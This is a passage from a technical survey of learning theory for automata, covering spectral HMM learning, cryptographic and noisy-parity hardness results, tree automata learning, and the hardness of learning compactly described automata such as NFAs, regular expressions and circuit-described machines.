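Buna-Marginean and colleagues extend the method to automata whose weights may depend polynomially on the length of the input. Such automata can compute the factorial of a string's length, which grows too fast for any ordinary weighted automaton.

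*Learning of Structurally Unambiguous Probabilistic Grammars* (Fisman, Nitay and Ziv-Ukelson, 2022) shows that the version of the algorithm that reads trees can produce negative weights even when the target is a probability distribution. The learned model still computes the correct values, so the negative weights matter only to someone who wants to interpret them as probabilities of moving between states.

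### The spectral method

Few environments report the exact probability of a string. A learner can estimate probabilities by counting, but it then has to solve its linear equations with slightly wrong numbers. Hsu, Kakade and Zhang (2008), in *A Spectral Algorithm for Learning Hidden Markov Models*, proved that this works for a large class of HMMs. Their algorithm has three steps:

1. Draw many independent sequences and count how often each symbol, pair and triple occurs at the start.
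2. Put the pair frequencies in a matrix, which is a finite corner of the Hankel matrix. Factor it with a singular value decomposition, which sorts its directions by strength, and keep the m strongest, where m is the number of hidden states.
3. For each symbol x, find the operator that turns the matrix of pairs into the matrix of triples with x in the middle.

With the two coins, the pairs heads-heads and tails-tails each have frequency 10/32, and the two mixed pairs each have frequency 6/32. The triple heads-heads-heads has frequency 7/32, and the other three triples with heads in the middle each have frequency 3/32. Solving for the heads operator gives the matrix with rows (13/16, −3/16) and (3/16, 3/16).

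Applying this operator to (1/2, 1/2), the probabilities of heads and tails on the first toss, gives (5/16, 3/16), the probabilities of heads-heads and heads-tails. After three applications the first entry is 41/256, the correct probability of four heads in a row, even though the learner only counted sequences of up to three tosses. The operator's eigenvalues are 3/4 and 1/4, the biases of the two coins, so the learner can find the biases without ever observing which coin was tossed.

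The proof assumes that every hidden state has nonzero probability at the start, and that the output and transition matrices both have rank m. The rank condition fails if one state's output distribution is a mixture of the others'. This happens if we add a fair coin to the example, because a single toss of it has the same distribution as an even mixture of the two biased coins. The matrix of pairs then has rank 2, as if there were no third state. Treating two tosses as one symbol fixes this example, because the fair coin gives two heads with probability 1/4, while the mixture does so with probability 5/16.

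Even when the ranks are right, the smallest singular values, which measure how near a matrix is to having lower rank, must not be too close to zero. The leading term of the sample bound grows with the inverse square of one of them and the inverse fourth power of another. If the coins land heads 51% and 49% of the time instead of 75% and 25%, the bound grows by a factor of about 10¹⁴. This is a limit on what the proof guarantees, and the version of the algorithm it analyses wastes data by ignoring everything after the third symbol. Errors can also push the estimated probabilities below 0 or above 1, which Hsu and colleagues handle with heuristics such as clipping.

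### Two kinds of hardness

Abe and Warmuth (1992), in *On the Computational Complexity of Approximating Distributions by Probabilistic Automata*, showed that the number of examples needed is roughly proportional to the number of transition probabilities, and otherwise grows as a low-degree polynomial in the string length and the accuracy and confidence parameters. Lack of data therefore does not make the general problem hard. They then asked how long it takes to find a nearly best automaton with a given number of states when the data can come from any source.

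Learning even two-state probabilistic automata is infeasible if the alphabet can grow, unless every problem in NP has a fast randomized algorithm. In the hard instances, the task is to find the two-state automaton that makes a single long string w most probable. Abe and Warmuth encode a logical formula in w so that each assignment of its variables corresponds to one deterministic two-state machine. The main difficulty is that infinitely many other machines lie between these deterministic ones. The proof shows that any machine that does reasonably well on w must be close to a deterministic one whose assignment satisfies the formula. Even coming within a factor of 2^(|w|^(1−α)) of the best probability is NP-hard for any constant α > 0, while a one-state machine trivially comes within 2^|w|.

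This result covers only proper learners that must handle sources no small automaton describes. *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) removed both restrictions. The construction starts from a secret subset of n − 1 bit positions. The automaton has two parallel tracks, one for an even number of 1s so far in the secret positions and one for an odd number. At each step it outputs a random bit, and it switches tracks if that bit is a 1 in a secret position. At the end it outputs the parity, 0 for even or 1 for odd, but with a fixed probability, say 10%, it outputs the wrong bit.

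Each string is then a random input with a noisy label. Without the noise, linear algebra would recover the secret subset from about n strings. With 10% noise and 100 bits, the chance that 100 labels are all correct is about one in 38,000, so a learner could keep trying new samples until it succeeded. With 1,000 bits, the chance that 1,000 labels are all correct is about one in 10⁴⁶, which makes this infeasible. The learner also can't approach the answer gradually, because a guess that is wrong about a single position agrees with the true parity on exactly half of all inputs, no better than chance. Giapitzakis and colleagues note that this prevents any efficient algorithm that relies only on statistical averages from learning parities on uniform inputs, even without noise. The best known method for the noisy problem is only slightly faster than exponential.

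If the noisy parity problem is hard, no fast learner can produce an evaluator, a program that computes a good approximation to the probability of any string, whatever form the evaluator takes. Such an evaluator would solve the problem, because one could predict the label of an input x by comparing the probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1. The automaton that generates these labeled inputs has only about 2n states and is deterministic, since the current state and the output bit together determine the next state. Someone who already has the automaton can therefore work out its current state from the output, but a learner who sees only the output cannot.

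A generator, which produces random strings from roughly the right distribution, may be easier to learn than an evaluator. Kearns and colleagues' hardness proof for generators covers only the much richer class of distributions that small circuits produce, and it assumes that one-way functions exist. An agent that must forecast what follows a particular history needs something closer to an evaluator.

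Noisy parity is the standard obstacle in this area, and the hardness of its sparse version is one of the cryptographic assumptions used to show that DFAs are hard to learn. *New Statistical and Computational Results for Learning Junta Distributions* (2025) proves that sparse noisy parity is computationally equivalent to learning a distribution over n bits in which only k unknown positions carry any structure, so a much faster algorithm for either problem would be a breakthrough for both.

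### States that differ visibly

Deterministic probabilistic automata become feasible to learn if their states behave differently enough. Two states are μ-distinguishable if, for some string, the probability that the machine outputs exactly that string and then stops differs by at least μ between them. Dana Ron, Yoram Singer and Naftali Tishby used this condition in 1995 to learn machines without cycles. *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata* (Clark and Thollard, 2004) extended their result to machines with cycles.

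The algorithm is a statistical form of state merging. It builds a graph of states outwards from the start state and collects, for each candidate state, the endings of all sample strings that pass through it. Once a candidate has enough endings, the algorithm compares their frequencies with those of each state already in the graph. It merges the candidate with an existing state if no ending's frequency differs by more than μ/2 between them. A candidate that matches no existing state becomes a new state. The algorithm groups states that the sample rarely reaches into a single catch-all state.

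In the noisy parity machine, the two tracks are nearly indistinguishable by this measure. With 99 random bits still to come and 10% noise, any particular ending has probability 0.9/2⁹⁹ from one track and 0.1/2⁹⁹ from the other, so μ is about 10⁻³⁰. The number of samples is polynomial in 1/μ, which here is exponential in the length of the string. The theorem therefore gives no efficient guarantee for the hard machines, but it still allows cycles and large numbers of states. Learners that work from statistics of limited precision cannot avoid some dependence of this kind.

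Clark and Thollard also need a bound on the expected length of the string generated from each state, because they measure error by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average number of extra bits needed to encode data with the learned distribution instead of the true one. Without the bound, the machine could enter a state only once in a million strings but then stay there for a million symbols. That state would add as much to the average as a state visited once in every string, yet a sample may well miss it.

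The sample sizes are polynomial but very large. For a machine with three states, two symbols, μ = 0.1, expected lengths of at most 10, an error of 0.1 and 99% confidence, the formulas in the proof require more than 10²⁵ strings at each step. The theorem is better evidence about which machines are learnable in principle than about how much data a practical program would need.

### Predicting with a short memory

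A learner that only has to predict the next symbol may not need to recover the machine. Sharan, Kakade and colleagues (2016), in *Prediction with a Short Memory*, proved that, for any HMM with n hidden states, a predictor that uses only the last (log n)/ε symbols has an average KL error of at most ε relative to a predictor that uses the HMM and the full history. The short-memory predictor can be as simple as a table of what followed each window of that length in the past.

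This is because the past of an HMM with n hidden states can carry at most log n bits of information about its future, since everything relevant passes through the current hidden state. Whenever the short-memory predictor does badly, the symbol it failed to predict gives information about the past, and that symbol is now in the window. Because this information is limited to log n bits, there cannot be many bad predictions in a row. This holds even for a machine whose state always depends on where it started, such as one that repeats a fixed sequence of a million bits. In a typical sequence of that length, the last 40 bits are enough to find the position.

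The drawback is the size of the table. With 1,024 hidden states, the past carries at most 10 bits of information about the future. A window of 20 symbols brings the average error down to half a bit, and over a binary alphabet there are about a million such windows. Reducing the error to a tenth of a bit takes a window of 100 symbols, which has about 10³⁰ possible values. Sharan and colleagues give evidence that no efficient algorithm can do much better in general. For large alphabets, their evidence assumes that it is hard to show that certain random constraint problems have no solution. For small alphabets, it assumes that learning parity functions from noisy data is hard. Without a limit on computing time, far fewer observations would be enough.

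A low average error can also hide a failure to predict the symbol that matters. In the noisy parity machine with 100 random bits, a predictor that always assigns equal probability to 0 and 1 is exactly right about every bit except the last. Its error on the last bit is about 0.53 bits, which averages to only 0.005 bits per symbol over the string, even though it has learned nothing about the only predictable symbol. Sharan and colleagues similarly suggest that average error may be the wrong target where long-range structure matters. It is an especially poor target for an agent whose reward depends on that last bit.

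### Choosing the history

Queries let learners get around the cryptographic hardness of learning DFAs. For a random source, a natural query is to fix the beginning of a sequence and sample a random continuation. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) studies learners that can do this. Such queries make noisy parity easy to learn. The learner sets one input bit to 1 and the rest to 0, then samples the label repeatedly. If the label is usually 1, that position belongs to the secret subset. With 100 positions and 10% noise, 25 samples per position are enough to recover the whole subset with about a one in 62,000 chance of error.

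Their general algorithm is a statistical version of L*. It looks for a small set of histories whose distributions over futures span those of all other histories, then estimates one operator per symbol and time step. When the learner can ask for exact conditional probabilities, the algorithm works for every HMM. With samples alone, its running time depends on what they call fidelity, which measures how robust the estimated equations are to small errors. Fidelity is high for noisy parity (0.32 at 10% noise) and for HMMs that meet the spectral method's conditions with singular values that are not too small. Other HMMs have exponentially low fidelity, and Kakade and colleagues left open whether those are efficiently learnable.

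Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, showed that fidelity is unnecessary. Their algorithm learns any distribution over sequences of length T in time polynomial in T, the alphabet size, the inverse of the allowed error and the distribution's rank. This is the rank of the matrix whose entries are the probabilities of futures given histories, the counterpart of the Hankel matrix. The rank never exceeds the number of hidden states and can be exponentially smaller.

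The main difficulty was that errors accumulate. Each new symbol requires multiplying by another estimated matrix, and if each multiplication enlarged the error by 10%, a hundred of them would enlarge it almost 14,000 times. After each multiplication, Liu and Moitra project the result back onto a suitable set of distributions, choosing the closest one in KL divergence. Projections of this kind have a contraction property that stops the errors from compounding. However, they make the learned model slower to use, because each symbol it generates requires solving an optimization problem.

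This kind of access is much more practical for some sources than for others. A user can start a language model from any prompt, and Kakade and colleagues suggest that annotators could complete prompts or experts could demonstrate a task from a chosen state. An agent that acts in the world usually can't be restarted from a chosen state.

The theory has come closest to systems in use in its work on language models. *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (2025) replaces the probabilities in the matrix with logits, the raw scores that a language model converts into next-token probabilities. The matrix of logits needs to have only approximately low rank, which the paper presents as a reasonable approximation for modern language models. A learner that can query the logits can then efficiently learn a close copy of the model. The theorem applies to copying an existing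 model and does not explain how training on ordinary text finds such a model.

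## Tree automata and hypotheses about computations

The automata described so far read strings, which suits an agent whose observations arrive one after another. Programs, formulas and sentences have parts nested inside parts, to any depth. Trees represent this nesting directly, and automata can read them too. L* needs only small changes to learn tree automata, although branching makes their tables and counterexamples much larger.

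### Reading from the leaves up

Each symbol in these trees has a fixed arity, the number of branches below it. In Boolean expressions, TRUE and FALSE have arity 0, NOT has arity 1, and AND and OR have arity 2. A bottom-up tree automaton assigns a state to every leaf, then to each higher node based on the node's symbol and the states of its branches. It accepts the tree if the root's state is accepting.

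Kopystiański and Otop use a two-state automaton that evaluates Boolean expressions. State 1 means true and is accepting:

| Symbol | State of the node |
|---|---|
| TRUE | 1 |
| FALSE | 0 |
| NOT | 1 if its branch is in state 0, otherwise 0 |
| AND | 1 if both branches are in state 1, otherwise 0 |
| OR | 0 if both branches are in state 0, otherwise 1 |

On AND(OR(FALSE, TRUE), NOT(FALSE)), the OR node and the NOT node both get state 1, so the root does too. No DFA can evaluate such expressions when they are written as strings, because it would have to store an unfinished operation for every open bracket, and any number of brackets can be open at once.

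A string is a tree in which every symbol has one child, except for a marker at the bottom, which has none. Every DFA is therefore a tree automaton, so learning tree automata from random examples is at least as hard as learning DFAs.

### Contexts instead of suffixes

L* distinguishes two prefixes by adding the same suffix to both. For trees, the counterpart of a suffix is a context, which is a tree with one hole (written □). Two trees lead to the same state of the smallest automaton exactly when every context gives the same result for both.

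The observation table now has trees as rows and contexts as columns. Its lower part contains every tree formed by putting one symbol on top of trees from the upper part. For the Boolean evaluator, the upper part needs only TRUE and FALSE. Adding NOT, AND and OR on top gives ten more trees, and the bare hole is the only context needed. After 12 membership queries, the learner's first guess is correct.

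An example from *MAT Learners for Recognizable Tree Languages and Tree Series* (Drewes, 2009) needs more contexts. The trees have leaves a, one-branch nodes g and two-branch nodes f, and the target accepts a tree if no node is directly below a node with the same symbol. The learner first guesses that the target accepts everything, and the teacher answers with g(g(a)). The trees a and g(a) have had equal rows so far, but putting g on top of them gives different results, so the learner adds the context g(□). Its second guess still confuses trees that have f at the top with the leaf a. A counterexample with one f below another leads it to add f(□, a), and its third guess is correct:

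| Tree | □ | g(□) | f(□, a) | What the state records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 1 | 1 | valid, with a at the top |
| g(a) | 1 | 0 | 1 | valid, with g at the top |
| f(a, a) | 1 | 1 | 0 | valid, with f at the top |
| g(g(a)) | 0 | 0 | 0 | already breaks the rule |

The learner makes at most as many equivalence queries as there are states, as for strings. But the tables are larger, because a symbol with k branches needs an entry for every combination of k states. With ten states, that is 100 entries for a symbol with two branches and a million for one with six. The learner's running time is polynomial in the number of transitions and in m^r, where m is the size of the largest counterexample and r is the largest number of branches of any symbol.

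Drewes and Högberg, in *Query Learning of Regular Tree Languages*, reduced the running time by ignoring dead trees, those that no accepted tree contains. In the example, g(g(a)) is dead, and only seven of the full automaton's 21 transitions can occur in an accepted tree. With n states and t transitions remaining, their learner runs in time of order r·n·t·(n + m), so r is no longer an exponent of m. However, it may need up to n + t + 1 equivalence queries. In the example, that limit is 11, compared with four for the simpler learner.

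### Sentences with brackets

A context-free grammar is a list of rules for building phrases out of smaller phrases. For example, the rules X → ab and X → aXb generate the set of all strings of a's followed by equally many b's, a set no DFA can recognize. Such grammars describe most of the syntax of programming languages. Fisman and colleagues cite a 1995 proof that learning them from plain strings is as hard as important cryptographic problems, even with both membership and equivalence queries.

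The difficulty can disappear if the learner also sees how each sentence is bracketed. The phrase "old men and women" has two readings, ((old men) and women) and (old (men and women)), and the brackets show which one is meant. The brackets have no labels, so the learner still has to work out what kinds of phrases there are. *Learning Context-Free Grammars from Structural Data in Polynomial Time* (Sakakibara, 1988) showed how to do this with queries about bracketed strings.

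A bracketed string is a tree, and for any context-free grammar some tree automaton accepts exactly the correctly bracketed sentences. The tree version of L* can therefore learn this automaton. Its states are the kinds of phrases, and its transitions are the grammar's rules. In the example, the teacher accepts (a(ab)b) but rejects ((aa)(bb)), although both contain the string aabb. The learner finds a state X for balanced blocks and two transitions into it, one from a and b and the other from a, X and b. Read backwards, these are the grammar's two rules, X → ab and X → aXb. The learned grammar generates the right bracketings as well as the right sentences.

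Sakakibara's algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the largest counterexample and the number of states of the smallest tree automaton. That automaton can be exponentially larger than the grammar. For example, a grammar of about two dozen short rules can generate the bit strings whose tenth bit is 1 from left to right, with brackets of the form (1(0(1(…)))). All strings of the same length then have the same brackets, so the brackets give no information about the grammar. A bottom-up automaton starts at the innermost bracket and reads the string backwards, so it needs more than a thousand states, like a DFA that checks the tenth bit from the end.

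This is why Sakakibara's result is consistent with the hardness of learning NFAs from queries. A grammar can generate the same language as an NFA without being much longer, but its brackets all nest in the same direction, so they don't help the learner. Visible structure makes a hard class easy to learn only if it supplies information that the learner would otherwise have to guess.

Program code and data formats such as JSON mark much of their nesting with brackets, so this information is often available. In *Learning of Tree Automata Applied to Neural Language Acceptors*, da Silva and Yovine (2026) use such nesting to extract grammars from transformers. A learner can also identify some restricted classes of grammars without brackets, from example sentences and membership queries. Kanazawa reviews these classes in *Learning Context-Free Grammars from Positive Data and Membership Queries*.

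### Weighted tree automata

A weighted tree automaton gives each node a vector of n numbers instead of a state. At a node with two branches, it multiplies every entry of one branch's vector by every entry of the other's, then takes fixed weighted sums of the n² products. Marušić and Worrell (2015), in *Complexity of Equivalence and Learning for Multiplicity Tree Automata*, give an example that does arithmetic with two numbers per node. A subtree with value v has the vector (1, v). If the other branch has the vector (1, w), the four products are 1, w, v and vw. A plus node combines them into (1, v + w) and a times node into (1, vw).

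Since these automata can multiply, checking whether two of them agree on every tree involves comparing the results of long calculations. Marušić and Worrell proved that this is exactly as hard as polynomial identity testing, the problem of deciding whether a polynomial written as a series of additions, subtractions and multiplications cancels to zero, as (x + y)(x − y) − x·x + y·y does. Multiplying everything out can take exponentially long. Randomized algorithms solve it quickly, but finding a fast deterministic one was a long-standing open problem when they wrote. A teacher that can use random numbers can therefore answer equivalence queries efficiently. For nondeterministic tree automata without weights, the same check provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

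Counterexamples can also be too large to write out in full. Marušić and Worrell describe an automaton with n states that gives a nonzero value to only one tree, the perfectly balanced binary tree with n levels. If the learner guesses that the value is always zero, this tree is the only counterexample. With 40 states, it has about a trillion nodes. But all its subtrees of the same height are identical, so 40 lines are enough to describe it if each line after the first uses the previous line's tree twice. This representation, which shares repeated subtrees, is called a directed acyclic graph (DAG).

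An earlier algorithm by Amaury Habrard and Jose Oncina can't take advantage of this short form. The rows of its Hankel matrix are trees and the columns are contexts, and the algorithm adds a column for every context in the counterexample. The balanced tree has a different context for each of its trillion nodes. Marušić and Worrell's algorithm instead checks the 40 distinct subtrees, from smallest to largest, until it finds one where its guess is wrong.

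The algorithm needs at most n + 1 equivalence queries and |A|² + |A|·s membership queries, where |A| is the number of entries in the target automaton's tables and s is the number of nodes in the largest counterexample, written as a DAG. s can stay small because the teacher can always find a counterexample with at most as many distinct subtrees as the total number of states in the guess and the target.

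Learning still takes many queries when symbols have high arity. A symbol of arity r adds n^(r+1) entries to |A|. With 20 states, this is 8,000 entries for a symbol with two branches and 64 million for one with five. Marušić and Worrell proved that any learner that works for every number system (strictly, every field) needs at least about |A| queries in the worst case. Storing only the nonzero entries might make some automata exponentially smaller, but Marušić and Worrell consider it difficult to learn the smallest automaton in that form. The same automaton can have few nonzero entries or many, depending on the coordinates chosen for its vectors.

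Fisman and colleagues combined weights with bracketed sentences to learn both the rules and the probabilities of probabilistic grammars. Their algorithm runs in polynomial time if the grammar can derive each bracketed sentence in only one way.

### Learning with known equations

A learner often knows some facts about its target in advance, such as that (x + y) + z always equals x + (y + z). Kopystiański and Otop let the user state such facts as rewrite rules, which say that replacing one pattern in a tree with another never changes whether the target accepts it. Before making an equivalence query, their learner checks its guess against each rule:

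1. It assigns a state of the guessed automaton to each variable in the rule and computes the resulting state for each side.
2. If the two sides agree for every assignment, the guess obeys the rule.
3. If they disagree, the learner replaces the variables with trees that lead to those states and puts both sides into a context that tells the resulting states apart. The guess then accepts one of the two trees and rejects the other, although the rule says the target must treat them alike.
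4. One membership query shows which tree the guess got wrong, and that tree serves as the counterexample.

With n states and k variables there are n^k assignments, so the check takes polynomial time if k is fixed. In general it is coNP-complete, so a polynomial-time method would imply P = NP. The proof uses the two-state Boolean evaluator. A rule that rewrites a formula to TRUE is correct for that automaton exactly when the formula is true under every setting of its variables, and no known polynomial-time algorithm decides this.

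Kopystiański and Otop tested the method on randomly generated automata. Associativity, the rule about x, y and z above, reduced the average number of equivalence queries from 12 to 2.6. A version of distributivity, which moves a one-branch symbol past a two-branch one, reduced it from 13.4 to 4.85. Commutativity, the rule that swapping two branches changes nothing, did not help. The learner's table already includes both orders of every pair of branches, so its guesses satisfy the rule anyway.

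The associativity rule helps because a tree automaton needs extra states to give the same answer whatever the tree's shape. Suppose a tree's leaves spell out a binary number, and the target accepts multiples of 3 regardless of shape. A DFA needs three states for this. A tree automaton may read a block of bits from the middle of the number before the bits that come earlier, so it has to record how the block would change each of the three possible remainders. There are six possible changes, so it needs six states. In the experiments, DFAs with 2 to 16 states became tree automata with 20 to 200.

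When the teacher could only approximate equivalence queries by testing random trees, the associativity rule raised the share of automata learned correctly from 91.3% to 96.7%. The distributivity rule raised it only from 90.3% to 91.2%.

Another approach builds the equations into the inputs. Van Heerdt and colleagues derived a general form of L* that also works when certain trees count as the same object, for example when they differ only in the order of their branches.

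### Beliefs about what programs output

Kosoy used tree automata to represent an agent's beliefs about computations. Unlike observations, computations don't arrive in a natural order, but programs have a tree structure. A tree automaton whose states encode information about a program's output is therefore a hypothesis about all the programs in a language at once.

For example, take programs that combine whole numbers by adding, multiplying and squaring. An automaton with the states "even" and "odd" gives the parity of every result. If a program starts with 3 and squares it 100 times, the output has about 6 × 10²⁹ digits, far too many to write down. The automaton reads the program's 101 nodes and ends in the state "odd". An agent could learn this automaton with the tree version of L* by running short programs.

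Exact hypotheses soon become impossible in richer languages. If programs can also test whether two numbers are equal, the context EQUALS(□, 7) separates programs that output 7 from all others. Every other number has a similar context, so an automaton that correctly predicts every test would need infinitely many states. A finite tree automaton can still capture regularities such as parity.

Kosoy would also like hypotheses to ignore differences that don't affect what a program means, such as whether a function's input is named x or y. She suggests allowing infinitely many states, as long as they fall into finitely many groups whose members differ only by a renaming of variables. *Active Learning for Deterministic Bottom-up Nominal Tree Automata* (2022) extends L* to tables whose rows fall into finitely many such groups. *Learning Automata with Name Allocation* (2025) gives a learner for strings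 and trees that ignores the names of bound variables, such as function inputs. When built on L*, it needs only polynomially many queries. Kosoy considers it an open problem which other notions of program equivalence lead to automata that are practical to compute with.

She points out two limits of ordinary tree automata. The first concerns uncertainty. Suppose an agent thinks that a slow subroutine s is equally likely to output 0 or 1. The program XOR(s, s) must output 0 because its two inputs are the same. But a probabilistic tree automaton chooses a state for each copy of s independently, so it assigns probability one half to the output 1. The agent also couldn't learn anything about one copy by seeing the other output 1. The automaton can't correct for this by checking whether the two branches are identical because, as Kopystiański and Otop note, tree automata can't test subtrees for equality.

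Kosoy's proposed repair first represents programs as DAGs, so a program can define a subroutine once and use it many times. This is not enough by itself, because Marušić and Worrell proved that a weighted automaton gives a DAG the same value as the full tree it stands for, so it would still give the wrong probability for XOR(s, s). Kosoy also has the automata read from a shared supply of random bits. Identical subroutines read the same bits, even if the program defines them separately, so both copies of s give the same output and XOR(s, s) is always 0. She presents the construction as a sketch and has acknowledged an error in one part of it. The construction defines a class of hypotheses but does not include an algorithm for learning them.

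The second limit is size. An automaton that tracks 30 independent yes-or-no properties of a program needs 2³⁰ states, about a billion. Its table for a single two-branch symbol would have about 10¹⁸ entries. Yet 30 separate two-state automata, each tracking one property, need only 120 entries in total for that symbol. This is one reason Kosoy wants a compact language that builds large automata out of small ones.

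## Automata with short descriptions

Several compact languages for describing automata exist. For most of them, if standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no algorithm can learn every target in time polynomial in the length of its description. This is true even with membership queries, which make DFAs easy to learn.

### How much shorter a description can be

The bit strings whose tenth symbol from the end is 1 need 11 states in an NFA and 1,024 in a DFA. For the 20th symbol from the end, the numbers are 21 and 2²⁰, a little over a million. No smaller DFA works, because each of the 2²⁰ strings of 20 bits must lead to a different state. Any two of these strings differ at some position, and adding zeros to both until that position is 20th from the end gives one string that the DFA must accept and one that it must reject. It could not do both if the two original strings led to the same state.

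Running several machines side by side can save just as much. For each prime p from 3 to 23, the smallest DFA that accepts the binary multiples of p has p states. These eight DFAs have 98 states in total, and a number is divisible by all eight primes exactly when every DFA accepts it. A single DFA for the same test needs 111,546,435 states, the product of the eight primes.

Plain regular expressions build patterns from symbols using "or", concatenation and repetition. Some versions add intersection, which requires a string to match two patterns at once, or complement, which requires it not to match a pattern. Attias and colleagues collected the known worst cases for translating one kind of description into another:

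| From | To a DFA | To an NFA | To a plain regular expression |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | – | Polynomial | Exponential |
| NFA | Exponential | – | Exponential |
| Plain regular expression | Exponential | Polynomial | – |
| Expression with intersection | Doubly exponential | Exponential | Doubly exponential |
| Expression with complement | Tower | Tower | Tower |

A doubly exponential function such as 2^(2ⁿ) passes four billion at n = 5. A tower is a stack of powers, 2^(2^(2^…)), whose height grows with the length of the expression. A tower of five 2s has 19,729 digits. Removing complement can lengthen an expression this much because the obvious method is to convert the expression to a DFA, swap the accepting and rejecting states, and convert back. Each conversion can cause exponential growth, and nested complements require repeating the process at each level.

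Depending on the language being described, either a DFA or a regular expression can be exponentially shorter than the other, but an NFA never has to be much longer than either.

A circuit can describe the transitions even more compactly. The state is a block of b bits, and the circuit computes the next block from the current one and the next symbol, so a small circuit can describe 2^b states. It can simulate an NFA by using one bit for each state the NFA might be in, or a set of parallel machines by giving each its own bits. If the strings have a fixed length, it can also store the whole string and check it against an extended regular expression at the end. On such strings, the circuit therefore needs to be at most polynomially longer than any of the other descriptions.

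Attias and colleagues point out that every rule about strings of a fixed length is regular, because it accepts only finitely many strings. Knowing that a target is regular therefore doesn't help a learner rule out any candidates. Learning depends instead on which rules have short descriptions, and choosing a description language amounts to choosing a prior.

### Targets that give useless answers

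Eve could extract the secret RSA exponent from a decrypting DFA by asking whether it accepts lists that would never appear in her data. *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, by Angluin and Kharitonov, showed that membership queries like these can be useless for learning targets in some richer classes.

Their proof uses a stronger kind of encryption, which must stay secure even if the attacker can request the decryption of any strings she likes before she sees the message she has to break. Moni Naor and Moti Yung built the first such system, and refinements of it rely on the same assumptions that Kearns and Valiant used. A membership query about a valid input is then a request for a decryption, which the system is designed to withstand.

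The proof also has to handle invalid inputs. A small automaton can decrypt only if its input repeats the same list many times, and a learner might query a string whose copies differ. Rejecting every such string would give the learner no information, because it could have predicted the answer. But a DFA that does this has to store the whole first copy to check that the others match, which takes at least 2ⁿ states for a copy of n bits.

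An intersection of DFAs, which accepts a string only if all its machines do, can make this check with far fewer states than a single DFA. The first machine checks that the first bit is the same in every copy, the second machine checks the second bit, and so on. For copies of n bits, each machine needs about 3n states to track its position in the copy and whether its bit was 0, 1 or not yet seen. For copies of 2,048 bits, 2,048 machines with about 6,000 states each replace a single machine that would need at least 2^2048 states. One more machine does the decryption.

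An NFA can do the same by accepting every invalid string. It either guesses a bit position where two copies differ and accepts if the guess is right, or runs the decrypting DFA. So under these assumptions, no efficient algorithm can learn NFAs or intersections of DFAs for arbitrary distributions, even with membership queries.

Angluin and Kharitonov also studied DNFs, the rules made of alternatives. They proved that if certain one-way functions exist, queries don't affect whether DNFs are efficiently learnable. They attach a digital signature to every example, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The target gives the same answer to every string without a valid signature. The learner can't forge signatures, so it can already predict the answer to any query that goes beyond its examples.

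### Regular expressions

Attias and colleagues extended the result about DNFs to regular expressions by writing each alternative as a pattern. Take the rule "(A and not C and D) or (not B and C)" over four attributes. The first alternative describes strings that consist of a 1, any bit, a 0 and a 1. The second describes strings that consist of any bit, a 0, a 1 and any bit. With ∨ for "or", the whole rule becomes

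> (1(0∨1)01) ∨ ((0∨1)01(0∨1)).

This expression matches six of the 16 four-bit strings, exactly those that satisfy the rule. An expression of this form with m alternatives over n attributes has length proportional to mn.

The translation of DNFs into DFAs had to repeat the input once for each alternative, so a learner could query strings in which the copies differ. The translation into regular expressions uses the input only once. Every n-bit query about the expression is therefore also a query about the DNF, and the expression rejects strings of any other length. A learner that used queries to learn regular expressions would thus learn DNFs too.

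Attias and colleagues give these verdicts for small automata and short expressions:

| Description | Random examples, any distribution | Random examples, uniform | With queries, any distribution | With queries, uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | Hard | Hard | Efficient | Efficient |
| NFA | Hard | Hard | Hard | Open |
| Plain regular expression | Hard | Hard | Hard | Open |
| Expression with intersection or complement | Hard | Hard | Hard | Hard |

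"Hard" means that no efficient learner exists, even an improper one, if at least one of the four assumptions behind the hardness of DFAs holds. The required assumption varies from cell to cell. The result for plain expressions with queries also needs the one-way functions from Angluin and Kharitonov's theorem, and the results for random examples from the uniform distribution mostly rely on local pseudorandom generators.

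The hard expressions can be much shorter than the strings they describe. For instance, the results still hold if expressions for n-bit strings are limited to √n symbols. The proof pads the strings with zeros, which a short expression can match by repetition.

A regular expression with intersection can represent any Boolean formula. With four attributes A, B, C and D, "B is true" becomes (0∨1)1(0∨1)(0∨1), "and" becomes intersection, and "or" remains ∨. Complement can replace intersection, because "A and B" is the same as "not (not A or not B)". Michael Kharitonov showed in 1993 that Boolean formulas are hard to learn with queries, even from uniformly random strings, which is the reason for the last "hard" in the table.

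The two open cases are learning NFAs and learning plain regular expressions, both with queries under the uniform distribution. The translation from DNFs can't settle them, because DNFs are easy to learn in that setting. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (Servedio, 2025) describes Jeffrey Jackson's polynomial-time algorithm for doing so. No published result appears to have settled either case by December 2026. It is also unknown whether NFAs, which can be exponentially shorter than regular expressions, are harder to learn.

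### The pseudorandom-function barrier

Automata whose transitions are described by circuits are hard to learn in all four settings, and the proof is simpler. It uses a pseudorandom function family, which is a set of functions indexed by secret keys. Each function is quick to compute with its key, but without the key no fast algorithm can distinguish it from a function whose outputs are independent coin flips, even by querying it on inputs of the algorithm's choice. Such families exist if one-way functions do, and one-way functions could exist even if RSA is broken.

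An automaton described by a circuit can compute any of these functions. For 128-bit inputs, it stores each bit it reads in its state and counts how many it has read. On the last bit, the circuit applies the function, with the key built in, and the automaton moves to an accepting or rejecting state. The automaton has more than 2¹²⁷ states, but its circuit may need only tens of thousands of gates.

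Suppose a fast learner could predict such automata slightly better than chance. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, show how to turn a learner like this into a test for pseudorandomness:

1. Take a function that is either pseudorandom or truly random, and use it to answer all the learner's requests for examples and queries.
2. Draw a new random input and have the learner predict the output.
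3. Check the prediction against the function, and repeat the test to estimate how often the learner is right.

If the function is pseudorandom, the learner should be right noticeably more than half the time. If it is truly random, its output on an unseen input is a coin flip, so no learner can do better than 50%. A million queries cover less than one in 10³² of the 128-bit inputs, so the learner has almost certainly not seen the new one. The test therefore distinguishes the two kinds of function, which by definition no fast algorithm can do.

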